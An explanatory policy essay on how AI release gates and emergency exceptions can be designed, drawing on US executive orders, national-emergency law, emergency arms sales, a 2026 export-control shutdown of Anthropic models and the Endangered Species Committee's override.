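# Designing AI Release Gates That Stay Binding During Declared Emergencies

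## What a release gate is and how an emergency can open it

A release gate is a check that an AI model must pass before anyone may deploy it. A legislature can create one by statute, a president by directive, and a company by its own policy. Other industries have had similar gates for decades. In the United States, a drug maker needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before it may sell a new drug, an aircraft maker needs one certificate for a design and another to manufacture it, and the builder of a nuclear plant needs a construction permit and then an operating licence. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American courts would treat AI rules, calls such schemes "approval regulation" and considers AI gates at three points: before a developer trains a model, before it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and before it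 lets customers use the model over the internet while keeping the weights on its own machines.

The gate's placement matters in an emergency because some releases can't be reversed. A developer can cut off customers' access within hours, but no one can recall weights that strangers have already copied.

A gate delays a model's release, and in a war, an attack or a political crisis time is short. People who want the model out sooner then have an argument they lacked the week before, and it may be a good one. For example, a model that finds holes in software can help a hospital network under attack close them, though it can also help the attacker. Unlimited exceptions would leave the gate unable to stop anything, but allowing none risks repeal the first time the argument is strong. Most real designs fall between these extremes and differ in the kind of exception they allow.

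### Kinds of exception

A declared emergency is a formal finding, by a person or body with the authority to make it, that a crisis exists and that special powers or exceptions now apply. For example, a governor might proclaim a state of emergency before a hurricane. The declaration makes exceptions available, but a particular check may remain unchanged until someone uses one.

A waiver is an official's decision to drop a requirement in a given case. After several hurricanes, the US Secretary of Homeland Security has waived the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between American ports for American vessels, so that foreign tankers could bring in fuel. An override is a decision, by a body that exists for that purpose, to let through something that has failed or skipped the normal check. For example, a town's zoning board of appeals can permit a building that the zoning code forbids.

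Expedited review shortens the check without removing it, under a procedure written before the crisis. A passport office with an urgent counter still examines the applicant's documents, but in days instead of weeks. A break-glass exception lets a person act first, provided that the act is recorded and someone reviews it afterwards. Many hospitals let a doctor open an unconscious stranger's file this way. The software logs the access, and a privacy officer later asks the doctor to justify it.

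The practical difference between the emergency routes for releasing an AI model is whether anyone examines it before it reaches users. Someone does under expedited review, but possibly nobody does under a waiver or a break-glass exception. Under an override, a reviewer may have examined the model and objected to its release.

### Two directions of emergency power

A government can use emergency power to relax a gate, so that a model is released without review, or to close one. In June 2026, the US government closed a gate by using export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market (Fortune, 2026). Mark and Scher also discuss closing, writing that emergency powers may allow a government to restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency. They see approval regulation as a way to keep the situation from becoming an emergency.

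A timeout rule determines whether a model may be released when its review misses the deadline. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, worries that officials could hold a model back indefinitely. She wants a maximum period for government review and "a default to release at expiration", after which officials could keep a model back only by invoking a defined legal authority and stating their grounds. This default protects developers well, but in a crisis it also rewards anyone who can slow the reviewers down, because an unfinished review has the same effect as a pass. Forbidding release until the review is complete removes that incentive but lets an official block a product by doing nothing. A designer has to decide which failure is worse. The case for forbidding release is much stronger for a model whose weights would become public than for one that the developer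 can switch off.

### The gates that exist in late 2026

The main American arrangement rests on *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. In section 3, he told several departments to develop classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence service, consults other officials and then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The period runs back from the release to these partners, who may have the model well before the public does, so commentators are imprecise when they shorten it, as they often do, to 30 days before release.

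Participation is voluntary. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Fortune (2026), drawing partly on reporting by Axios, wrote that the framework calls for submitted models to stay in high-security environments during the review, with detailed access logs and limits on use by the developer's own employees.

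Government testing before release predates the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI accepted similar reviews by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in May 2026.

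On paper, then, the United States has a review but no gate, because no model is required to pass. The Center for American Progress disputes that the review is voluntary, arguing that the use of export controls against Anthropic works as a threat to every other developer. If that is right, the review does function as a gate, but only because the executive is willing to press companies. An executive that wanted a model released in a crisis would only have to stop pressing.

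The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*.) Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it, although the White House's December statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. None of these layers makes a release wait for the auditor's verdict.

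The pledges had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline and still release a model that no auditor had examined.

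Company policy can be stricter than any of this. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recounts that Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 because it considered the model too powerful for the general public. The model was unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could have reversed this decision without anyone's permission if only its own policy required the limit, and the same is true of any gate that rests on company policy alone.

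Unlike all of these, the European Union's AI Act is a statute, and it takes effect in stages. Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must complete a conformity assessment before sale, though Article 46 contains an emergency exception. Developers of the largest general-purpose models, which the Act identifies by a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, must evaluate and reduce serious risks, but no official approves the model before release.

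### Four ways through a gate

The most visible way to open a gate in an emergency is for an official to sign a document waiving the requirement and release the model. The document records a name, a date and usually a legal ground that a court can examine. Legislators can close this route with a bar on waiver, which forbids any official from setting the requirement aside, in an emergency or otherwise. The bar does not block the other three routes, and it gives a determined official a reason to try them.

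Officials can also keep the requirement but redefine what it covers. Executive Order 14409 does not publicly define a covered frontier model, and the threshold is classified. An NSA director under pressure could raise it, and outsiders would have no way to know. The Congressional Research Service lists narrow criteria among the order's possible coverage gaps, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that a dangerous model might pass without designation. A published compute threshold would be easier to monitor, but De Mooy points out that developers can keep training compute just under it, or add dangerous abilities afterwards with further training that uses too little compute to cross it. "Release" can also be defined narrowly. If a gate applies only to public release, giving a model to a ministry as a "pilot" or using it inside the company arguably does not count.

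A third way to open the gate is to rush the reviewer, which leaves the rule and its scope intact. The order allows at most 30 days for a review but sets no minimum, so a review of one afternoon would satisfy it. De Mooy adds that the order doesn't define when the clock starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when the time runs out. Reviews can be rushed in this way without a declared emergency. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives called for expedited testing of a model and that proper security checks did not accompany it. That account is second-hand, but it fits a recognisable pattern in which a review is called "expedited" when part of it has been skipped.

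Replacing the reviewer has the same effect as rushing one, and sometimes the reviewer lacks independence from the start. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both helps to set the benchmarks and decides which models meet them, with no outside validation. The NSA also belongs to the Defense Department, and three days after signing the order Trump issued a memorandum that, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. In wartime the reviewing agency would therefore also be a customer. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres test the models and report to the NSA. This would give the director better evidence, but the director would still make the decision, and the proposed centres work under Defense Department sponsorship.

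Finally, people can ignore the rule without anyone enforcing it. Trump called the September accord "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism behind it. Under section 5(c), a standard clause, Executive Order 14409 creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Neither document needs an emergency clause, since a company that skips a voluntary review breaks no law. Secrecy makes the rules even easier to ignore, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company is following them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Fortune, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology.

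### Five questions to put to any case

Emergencies have tested checks on drugs, dams, weapons and wiretaps far more often than checks on AI models. Five questions make those cases comparable.

1. Did emergency pressure fall on the check? A regulator who refuses applications in a quiet year has shown competence, and little about what would happen in a war.
2. Did the reviewers complete the check before release? Afterwards they can assign blame and sometimes order a withdrawal, but they can no longer prevent the first harm.
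3. Could the reviewer have refused? A reviewer whose "no" would have changed nothing was giving advice. The strongest answer is a veto holder, a person or body whose refusal stops a release and who does not answer to those who want it.
4. Did the exception end on time? A sunset clause, which ends a power or an exception on a fixed date unless someone actively renews it, supplies a date. Whether officials respect the date is a separate matter.
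5. Did anyone outside enforce the rule? A court, a legislature or an inspector with access can do this. If only the people under pressure were in a position to enforce it, its survival may have depended on their character.

A check has held if the answers to the first three questions are all yes. The last two help show whether it would hold again with different people or in a longer crisis. If a check held only because a stubborn official happened to be in the post, the case is weak evidence for the design.

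At present, an outsider could answer at most the first question about the review under Executive Order 14409, and only from news reports. De Mooy's proposals would change that with only a modest loss of secrecy: annual unclassified statistics on the models reviewed, the length of each review and its outcome, and a public log of waivers and extensions granted instead of reporting. A member of Congress could then see whether reviews had been cut from weeks to hours during a crisis, and whether they had returned to their earlier length.

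## Who may declare the emergency

Most emergency exceptions require someone to find that an emergency exists. That requirement constrains officials least when the body that wants the release also makes the finding. Suppose a law let a defence ministry deploy an unreviewed model whenever the minister certified an urgent military need. Even an honest minister would have a reason to favour release, because she would take the blame for a delay but perhaps never for a flaw that surfaced years later. Nobody with different incentives would have to agree with her. The US Endangered Species Act contains a roughly similar rule, under which the defence secretary alone makes a national security finding.

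The U.S. executive branch has certified its own emergencies for decades under two statutes, one general and one limited to arms sales, and both records are long enough to judge.

### The National Emergencies Act

In 1973 a special committee of the US Senate found four outdated national emergencies still in effect. Little's article for the History Channel lists Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, one declared by Truman, and two by Nixon. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and set a procedure for new ones.

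According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), a president declares an emergency by sending a proclamation to Congress and publishing it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. He must name the statutes whose powers he or his officials will use. The emergency ends after a year unless he publishes a notice continuing it, and Congress can end it sooner.

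The Act neither defines an emergency nor creates any emergency power. Those powers come from other statutes. One such power, mentioned in The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, waives rules on dumping garbage at sea. Diamond (2026) reports in *One Emergency After Another* that nearly 100 provisions can be used once an emergency is declared, with no other condition.

The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority in both houses, using a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court held such "legislative vetoes" unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha*. Congress now needs a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A president who declares an emergency can therefore usually stop Congress from ending it. In 2019 Congress voted to end the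 emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and the override failed. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency by joint resolution in April 2023, with President Biden's signature.

The annual renewal has proved to be a formality. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list current to 24 June 2026, shows at least 45 emergencies in force. (The Preamble counts 48. The exact number is uncertain because the list shows no renewal notice for several recent declarations.) Twelve of the 45 were more than twenty years old. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property. Another, from August 2001, kept export-control regulations in force after the statute authorizing them expired. Presidents have kept renewing that emergency even though Congress passed a permanent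 replacement for the statute in 2018. Missing the renewal deadline has also had little effect when a president wanted to keep an emergency. One concerning Iran's oil technically lapsed for two months in early 2018 because the notice came late, but the late notice continued it.

The totals make this record look worse than it is, because most of the old emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments and individuals that few members of Congress want to end. Still, a declared national emergency is no longer a sign that something urgent is happening. If a statute suspended a release gate "during a national emergency", the gate would have been suspended every day since November 1979.

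### What courts will check

Judges can sometimes block the use of emergency powers, as the Supreme Court did in February 2026. Trump had declared the trade deficit a national emergency in April 2025 and imposed worldwide tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets presidents restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. The Court held that the law did not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion echoed Justice Jackson's warning that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies", which Jackson gave in 1952 when the Court stopped Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War.

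The ruling addressed what the president may do in an emergency but did not decide whether one existed. Diamond explains that courts often treat a direct challenge to a declaration as a "political question", meaning one for the elected branches to decide. The trade-deficit emergency remained in effect, and according to the Brennan Center's list, Trump renewed it on 24 March 2026, about a month after losing the case.

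Courts can police an emergency power only as far as the statute gives them a standard to apply. Diamond cites a waiver in the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry, as an example of a provision with almost no standard. The waiver removes limits on the president's authority to direct investment, and its only criterion is that he has declared a national emergency. Trump used his declaration of an energy emergency to meet that criterion.

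Diamond wants judges to take a "harder look" at emergency actions, with evidentiary hearings and broader access to government documents. Some lower-court decisions support him. A Trump-appointed judge blocked the federalisation of National Guard troops in Oregon after finding the president's determination "simply untethered to facts", and five courts halted an attempt to stop offshore wind construction despite national security claims. But these cases do not yet amount to a general rule, and anyone drafting an AI gate would be unwise to count on one. It would be safer to make the exception depend on facts that a judge can ask for evidence of, for example that an attack on named infrastructure is under way and that no model already on the market can help stop it.

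### Emergency arms sales

The Arms Export Control Act contains a check that fairly closely resembles a release gate, holding up a transfer for a fixed period while outsiders review it. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) describes the procedure. The president must notify Congress 30 days before concluding a major sale, or 15 days for NATO members and a few other close partners, and Congress can use that time to pass a joint resolution forbidding it. Under section 36, he can skip the wait by stating that "an emergency exists" and that national security requires the sale immediately. He must attach a detailed justification, but he doesn't need anyone to accept it. In practice the secretary of state makes the determination, and his department also helps arrange the sales.

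For forty years presidents rarely used the clause. Giroti (2026), in *Made in the U.S.A*, counts three uses before 2019, for North Yemen and Saudi Arabia, in 1979, 1984 and 1990. That count may be slightly low, because the Congressional Research Service also names Israel and Kuwait among the earlier buyers. Since 2019, secretaries of state from both parties have used the clause in six years out of eight. The Congressional Research Service lists the cases up to March 2026, and Dawn's *US bypasses congressional review for military sales of $8.6 billion* (2026) reports the one in May.

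| Date | Secretary of state | Buyers | Main items |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Pompeo | Saudi Arabia, UAE, Jordan | 22 transfers, including precision-guided munitions |
| April 2022 | Blinken | Ukraine | Ammunition |
| December 2023 | Blinken | Israel | Tank and artillery rounds |
| April and May 2024 | Blinken | Ukraine | Missile-system support, three rocket launchers |
| February 2025 | Rubio | Israel | Bombs, guidance kits, bulldozers |
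| March 2026 | Rubio | Israel, UAE, Jordan, Kuwait | Bombs, missiles, radars, aircraft support |
| May 2026 | Rubio | Israel, Qatar, Kuwait, UAE | Air defence, laser-guided rockets |

The 2019 case looks most like an evasion. Members of Congress had put informal "freezes" on $8.1 billion in sales to the Saudi-led coalition fighting in Yemen, and according to *Congress and the Trump Administration Spar Over U.S. Arms Sales* (2021), Pompeo declared the emergency to get past them. Both houses passed three resolutions against the sales, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. Congress has never blocked a sale by such a resolution. It has more influence when it objects before the formal notice, but the emergency clause weakens that too. In September 2026 Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, refused to clear $2.8 billion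 in bombs for Israel. ABC News' *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration’s plan to sell heavy bombs* (2026) noted that Rubio could make another emergency determination.

The 2026 waivers are harder to judge because the United States really was at war with Iran and its partners wanted air defences. In a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, Meeks called the emergency one of the administration's "own creation". That may be true, but it doesn't reduce the need. A better objection is the timing. In March Rubio waived review of at least $16.5 billion in sales to the UAE, Jordan and Kuwait. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Emergency waivers move arms for Israel, UAE to speed lane*, Meeks found that only one of the items was available for export, and nearly all the sales announcements indicated that contractors still had to build the weapons. Some of the bombs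 for Israel did come from stock, but when a missile will take years to arrive, a month of review hardly adds to the delay. The May waiver also came more than three weeks into a fragile ceasefire.

An AI gate could turn that objection into a rule that whoever declares the emergency must show that people would be using the model before an ordinary review could finish. Many claims of urgency would fail this test, including most of those where a ministry needs months of integration work before it can run the model. Giroti proposes a larger change for arms sales, requiring Congress to approve the riskiest ones, so that a sale fails if Congress does nothing.

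### The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic closed a release gate rather than opening one, but it shows how little an American official needs to act on a claim of urgency about AI. On 12 June, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick immediately required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing two models, Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5, to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

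According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a "jailbreak", a way past the models' safeguards, in the previous 24 hours, and Amazon's chief executive had taken the finding to the treasury secretary. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences.

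Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), writing that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, someone had asked the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic had an interest in describing the problem as small. The two accounts also name different models, since the official spoke of a jailbroken Mythos and Anthropic of Fable. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without a published finding, which the Commerce Department could have produced under its existing testing agreement with Anthropic.

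The legal basis was also unusual. Rasser reports that officials relied on a 2018 statute, the Export Control Reform Act, and on the rules for "deemed exports", which treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. It is unsettled whether these rules cover a foreigner who types questions into a model on an American server, because the software never leaves the machine. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) had rated export regulations as likely to see further use in overseeing AI. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, May 2026) argued that the president lacked authority to compel vetting before release, but its shortlist of possible powers did not include export controls. The 2018 Act does not depend on a declared national emergency, so Lutnick did not need a proclamation or annual renewal.

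On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic, sued, arguing that no statute supported the directive. IEEPA, for instance, excludes "informational materials". Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, which had been central to the tariff ruling and requires clear authorisation from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic or political importance. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic began restoring access the next day, which is why some accounts say the shutdown lasted 18 days and others say 19.

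Rasser's main criticism is that a competitor's private report led to a worldwide shutdown with no independent check on whether the report was right. He would have a statutory agency test the claim and give officials a narrow power to act on the result, with automatic expiry unless they issued a written determination within 30 days. Anthropic also wants a statutory process under which the government could block unsafe releases. Separating the testing from the decision would also help when an official wanted a model released quickly, because the official would have to persuade an evaluator who had no stake in the answer.

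### Who could declare an emergency for an AI gate

Letting a single official decide is the fastest arrangement. Ball and Frazier describe an existing example, in which the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can unlock a response fund by finding that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". The definition covers likely harm to the economy or to "public confidence", and they think mass deployment of a model with strong hacking capabilities would probably meet it. Such a broad definition does little damage when the finding releases money and technical help. If a release gate used the same definition, one presidential appointee could open it in almost any month of the year.

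Requiring two agencies to agree makes a hasty or self-interested declaration harder, and emergency drug authorisation already uses a two-step declaration. In the United States, though, both agency heads usually answer to the same president, who can dismiss either. The requirement therefore adds little unless at least one agency has real independence, secured by measures such as the fixed terms and protected budget that Rasser wants for his review agency.

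Requiring a second agency to agree may also be too slow. During a cyberattack on hospitals, that agency may not have the facts, or may want another day to examine them, while the damage spreads. A deadline of a few hours would limit the delay, but there would also have to be a rule for what happens if the agency doesn't answer in time, with the same trade-off as for an unfinished review. If silence counted as refusal, one unreachable official could keep a useful defensive tool from the hospitals.

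Legislatures can act quickly despite their reputation for slowness, as South Korea's did in December 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on the evening of the 3rd. Under Article 77 of the constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demands it. Soldiers entered the building, and some members climbed over its fence to get in. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 of the 300 members voted, all of them against martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party. He lifted it before dawn. The Assembly could overrule the president by a majority vote that he could not veto, a power that Congress lost in *Chadha*. It was also lucky, because the rule would have achieved nothing if the soldiers had sealed the chamber in time.

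Germany requires the vote before the emergency begins. Under Article 115a of its Basic Law, the Bundestag, the lower house, declares a "state of defence" at the government's request by two-thirds of the votes cast, which must include a majority of its members, and the upper house must consent. If the Bundestag cannot meet in time, a standing joint committee of 48 members from both houses can decide by the same majority. If an armed attack has begun and neither body can act at once, the law treats the declaration as made at the moment of the attack. Germany has never used the procedure, so nobody knows how it would work under pressure. An AI release gate could use a similar small standing committee, whose members could hold security clearances and receive briefings on the models beforehand. Without that preparation, legislators would have to rely on the executive's account of the danger and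 might vote along party lines.

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman proposed making it progressively harder to prolong an emergency. The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend its powers for two months, 60 per cent for two more, 70 per cent for another two, and 80 per cent for each extension after that. Under this rule, few of the American emergencies would have lasted two years without very wide support. But slightly more than a fifth of the legislature could eventually end an emergency that was still real, and a president could restart the count by declaring a new emergency on similar facts. The rising majorities also limit how long an exception lasts without restricting what happens in the first two weeks. This is a further problem for AI, because no later vote could recall model weights that a developer published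 on the third day.

A numerical trigger is safer as a minimum condition than as the replacement for human judgment that some designers want. No one could declare an emergency below the number, and above it someone outside the requesting agency would still have to agree. De Mooy points out that export rules have long used published thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, so that companies know in advance where they stand. For AI, the usual candidate is training compute, which she calls "a screen, not a definition of risk". Compute also measures the model rather than the crisis, so an emergency trigger would have to count something like the number of hospitals offline or the confirmed attacks through one software flaw. The number would offer little protection if the person counting worked for the ministry that wanted the release. It also wouldn't cover a crisis that its drafters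 had not imagined, and an attacker could learn from a published trigger how much damage would put an unreviewed model into use.

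## An override made hard to use: the Endangered Species Committee

Since 1978 the US Endangered Species Act has included an override similar to one an AI gate might need. A committee of senior officials can allow a project that government biologists expect to threaten a species with extinction. The committee decided three applications in its first 47 years. Then, in March 2026, it exempted an entire regional industry at one short meeting, under a separate national security clause that officials had never used.

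### How a small fish led to the committee

Section 7 of the 1973 Endangered Species Act works much like a release gate. Before a federal agency builds, funds or permits anything that may affect a protected species, it must consult biologists at the National Marine Fisheries Service if the species lives in the sea, or at the Fish and Wildlife Service in most other cases. If the biologists conclude that the project would probably jeopardise the species' survival, they must propose an alternative that avoids the harm, if one exists. Most projects get through, sometimes with changes. The original Act made no exception for projects that could not be changed enough to avoid jeopardising a species.

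The Supreme Court faced such a project in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978). The Authority, a federally owned utility, had spent more than $100 million and almost finished the Tellico Dam, which would destroy the habitat of the snail darter, a fish about three inches long. The Court stopped construction, holding that Congress had meant "to halt and reverse the trend toward species extinction, whatever the cost". Justice Powell, dissenting, predicted that Congress would amend the Act, and within months it did, by creating the Endangered Species Committee, soon nicknamed the "God Squad".

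### What the committee must do

The interior secretary chairs the committee. The other federal members are the secretaries of agriculture and the army, the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, and the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The affected state has the seventh vote, and the president appoints its representative on the governor's recommendation. An exemption needs five of the seven votes.

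Kranz (2026), in *When National Security Meets Endangered Species*, describes the ordinary procedure, and Healthy Gulf's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) adds the deadlines. Only a federal agency, a governor or an applicant for a federal permit may request an exemption, and only after consultation has ended in a finding of jeopardy. The secretary responsible for the species then has about 20 days to check that the applicant consulted in good faith, fairly considered alternatives and did not irreversibly commit resources in a way that would rule those alternatives out. The secretary must reject any applicant who fails this check. The rule on commitments discourages an agency from building first and then arguing that stopping would cost too much, which is roughly what happened at Tellico.

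An administrative law judge next holds a public hearing in which opponents can take part. Within 140 days the secretary must send the committee a report on the alternatives, the public interest and possible ways to reduce the harm. The committee has another 30 days to decide, and to grant an exemption it must find that:

- no reasonable and prudent alternative exists;
- the project serves the public interest, and its benefits "clearly outweigh" those of alternatives that would spare the species;
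- the project is of regional or national significance;
- neither the agency nor the applicant has made a forbidden commitment of resources.

If the committee grants an exemption, it must also order mitigation, such as breeding the animals in captivity or buying habitat for them. The secretary of state can block an application by certifying that the exemption would breach a treaty, and opponents can challenge an exemption in a federal appeals court.

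### Three decisions

Congress made a special rule for the Tellico Dam that would exempt the project automatically if the committee missed a deadline. The committee met the deadline and, in early 1979, unanimously refused the exemption. Charles Schultze, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, said the dam's benefits would not cover even the cost of finishing it. The applicant was a federal agency and all the federal members served in the same administration, so officials can evidently reject their own government's project.

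The refusal lasted only months. Later in 1979, Congress exempted Tellico by name through a rider (a clause on a separate subject) in an energy and water spending bill. President Carter signed the bill, and the Authority completed the dam. The snail darter survived, partly because biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers. A committee created by statute can't stop Congress from passing another statute, but the rider still needed a majority in both houses and the president's signature.

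The committee also ruled in early 1979 on Grayrocks, a dam in Wyoming that would reduce the water reaching whooping crane habitat on the Platte River in Nebraska. It unanimously granted an exemption, on the condition that the owners honour a settlement requiring them to limit their water use and pay $7.5 million into a trust for the habitat. An unconditional exemption would not have secured that water or money for the cranes.

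The third case involved the northern spotted owl. The Bureau of Land Management sought exemptions for 44 timber sales on federal land in Oregon. According to Kranz, the interior secretary found 31 unsuitable, and in May 1992 the committee exempted the remaining 13. The vote was five to two, the narrowest majority the Act allows. Environmental groups sued, alleging that White House staff had privately pressed members to vote yes.

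Judge Reinhardt wrote the appeals court's 1993 opinion on that allegation in *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee*. The court held that the federal ban on privately lobbying officials who are deciding a formal case covered the committee and applied to the White House too. It said that decisions based on "private conversations and secret talking points" would defeat the public's right to attend the hearings and see the record. The court ordered an inquiry into who had spoken to whom, to be run by an administrative law judge from another agency. It never ruled on the exemption itself, because the Bureau withdrew the sales.

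After that the committee didn't meet for more than 30 years. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Act (ESA)* (2017) notes three other cases in which the process began but ended before a decision. It also notes that a long-running interest in exempting California water projects never led to an application. The demanding procedure probably explains much of this disuse. An applicant had to spend months arguing in public that a species should be put at risk, and might still lose, or win and then be sued. Low demand also explains some of it, because consultation usually produces a version of the project that can go ahead. None of the three cases arose in a war or a declared emergency, so the record offers little evidence of how the ordinary procedure would work in one.

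### The national security clause

The Act contains two emergency routes, and Congress drafted them very differently. The disaster route, which no president has used, lets the president exempt the repair or replacement of a public facility in a declared major disaster area. He must find that the work is necessary to prevent a recurrence and reduce potential loss of life, and that the emergency leaves no time for the ordinary procedure.

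The other route, section 7(j), is a single sentence. "Notwithstanding any other provision", the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the defence secretary finds it "necessary for reasons of national security". The sentence doesn't define national security, require evidence or set a time limit. The Congressional Research Service had read it as still requiring a committee meeting, a report and a formal vote, with the outcome fixed in advance. The government now reads it as also removing the requirements for an application, a hearing and a report.

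President Trump ordered the committee in January 2025 to meet at least quarterly, but it had no applications to consider. On 13 March 2026, two weeks into the war with Iran, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, that national security required an exemption for all oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. Burgum's public notice of the meeting, three days later, mentioned no applicant, no species and no national security finding. The Center for Biological Diversity (2026), a conservation group, sued to stop the meeting before it learned the legal basis from a government court filing on 25 March. Two days later a judge declined to intervene because holding a meeting was probably not a final decision that a court could review. The government published Hegseth's finding only after the vote.

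The committee met on 31 March in a closed room with a public livestream. *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections* (Stevenson and DiGiacomo-Rapp, 2026) reports that all six federal members voted for the exemption and said the law gave them no discretion. No state representative took part. Healthy Gulf puts the meeting at under 17 minutes, while Courthouse News' *Extinction committee strips protections from rare Gulf whale* puts it at 45. In the Oregon case, the committee met only after more than seven months of notices and hearings.

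Under the ordinary procedure, an applicant must show that no alternative exists, so the request would have failed at the start. In 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service had concluded that ships serving the oil industry would jeopardise Rice's whale, a species that lives only in the Gulf and may number as few as 51. But the Service had also proposed an alternative that it believed would avoid the danger, mainly monitoring and technology to help crews detect whales.

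### The case for the Gulf exemption

Hegseth first argued from supply, saying that the Gulf provides 15 per cent of the country's crude oil, and the war had restricted tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz and pushed petrol above $4 a gallon. The legal risk was also real. A federal court in Maryland had thrown out the previous biological opinion on Gulf drilling in August 2024, and environmental groups challenged its replacement the day it appeared. A valid opinion protects operators from liability when their ships accidentally harm a protected animal, and without one they could face criminal penalties.

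According to Harvard EELP's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*, Hegseth also wrote in the finding that another ruling of this kind could stop production, that the lawsuits took up officials' time, and that uncertainty disrupted operations that companies must plan years ahead. He saw no reason to wait for the threat to materialise during a war. Congress had also left the judgement to him, and a defence secretary may know things about fuel supplies that he can't discuss at a public hearing. The committee's order kept the existing whale protections in place, although the Harvard programme doubts that anyone could enforce them under the Act.

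But the evidence that the Act was restricting production is weak. Hegseth acknowledged that operations faced no halt at the time. The day after the vote, the Interior Department announced that Gulf output had reached a record 714 million barrels in 2025. Oil companies had also shown that they could defend themselves in court. Bloomberg Law's *Fisheries Service's Data Deemed Flawed on Oil Impact to Species* (2026) reports that Louisiana and fossil fuel groups won a case in January, when a judge found that the fisheries service had used poor data on the risk to the whale. According to Healthy Gulf, those plaintiffs then agreed that they needed no further relief to keep operating without disruption. Healthy Gulf opposes the exemption, but its account cites the court filing.

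An earlier court ruling had not led to the kind of shutdown that was feared. *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas* (Noe, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when the Maryland court threw out the earlier opinion, it delayed the effect for several months so that the fisheries service could write a new one. The environmental groups say they wanted more precautions for the whales and never asked for a shutdown.

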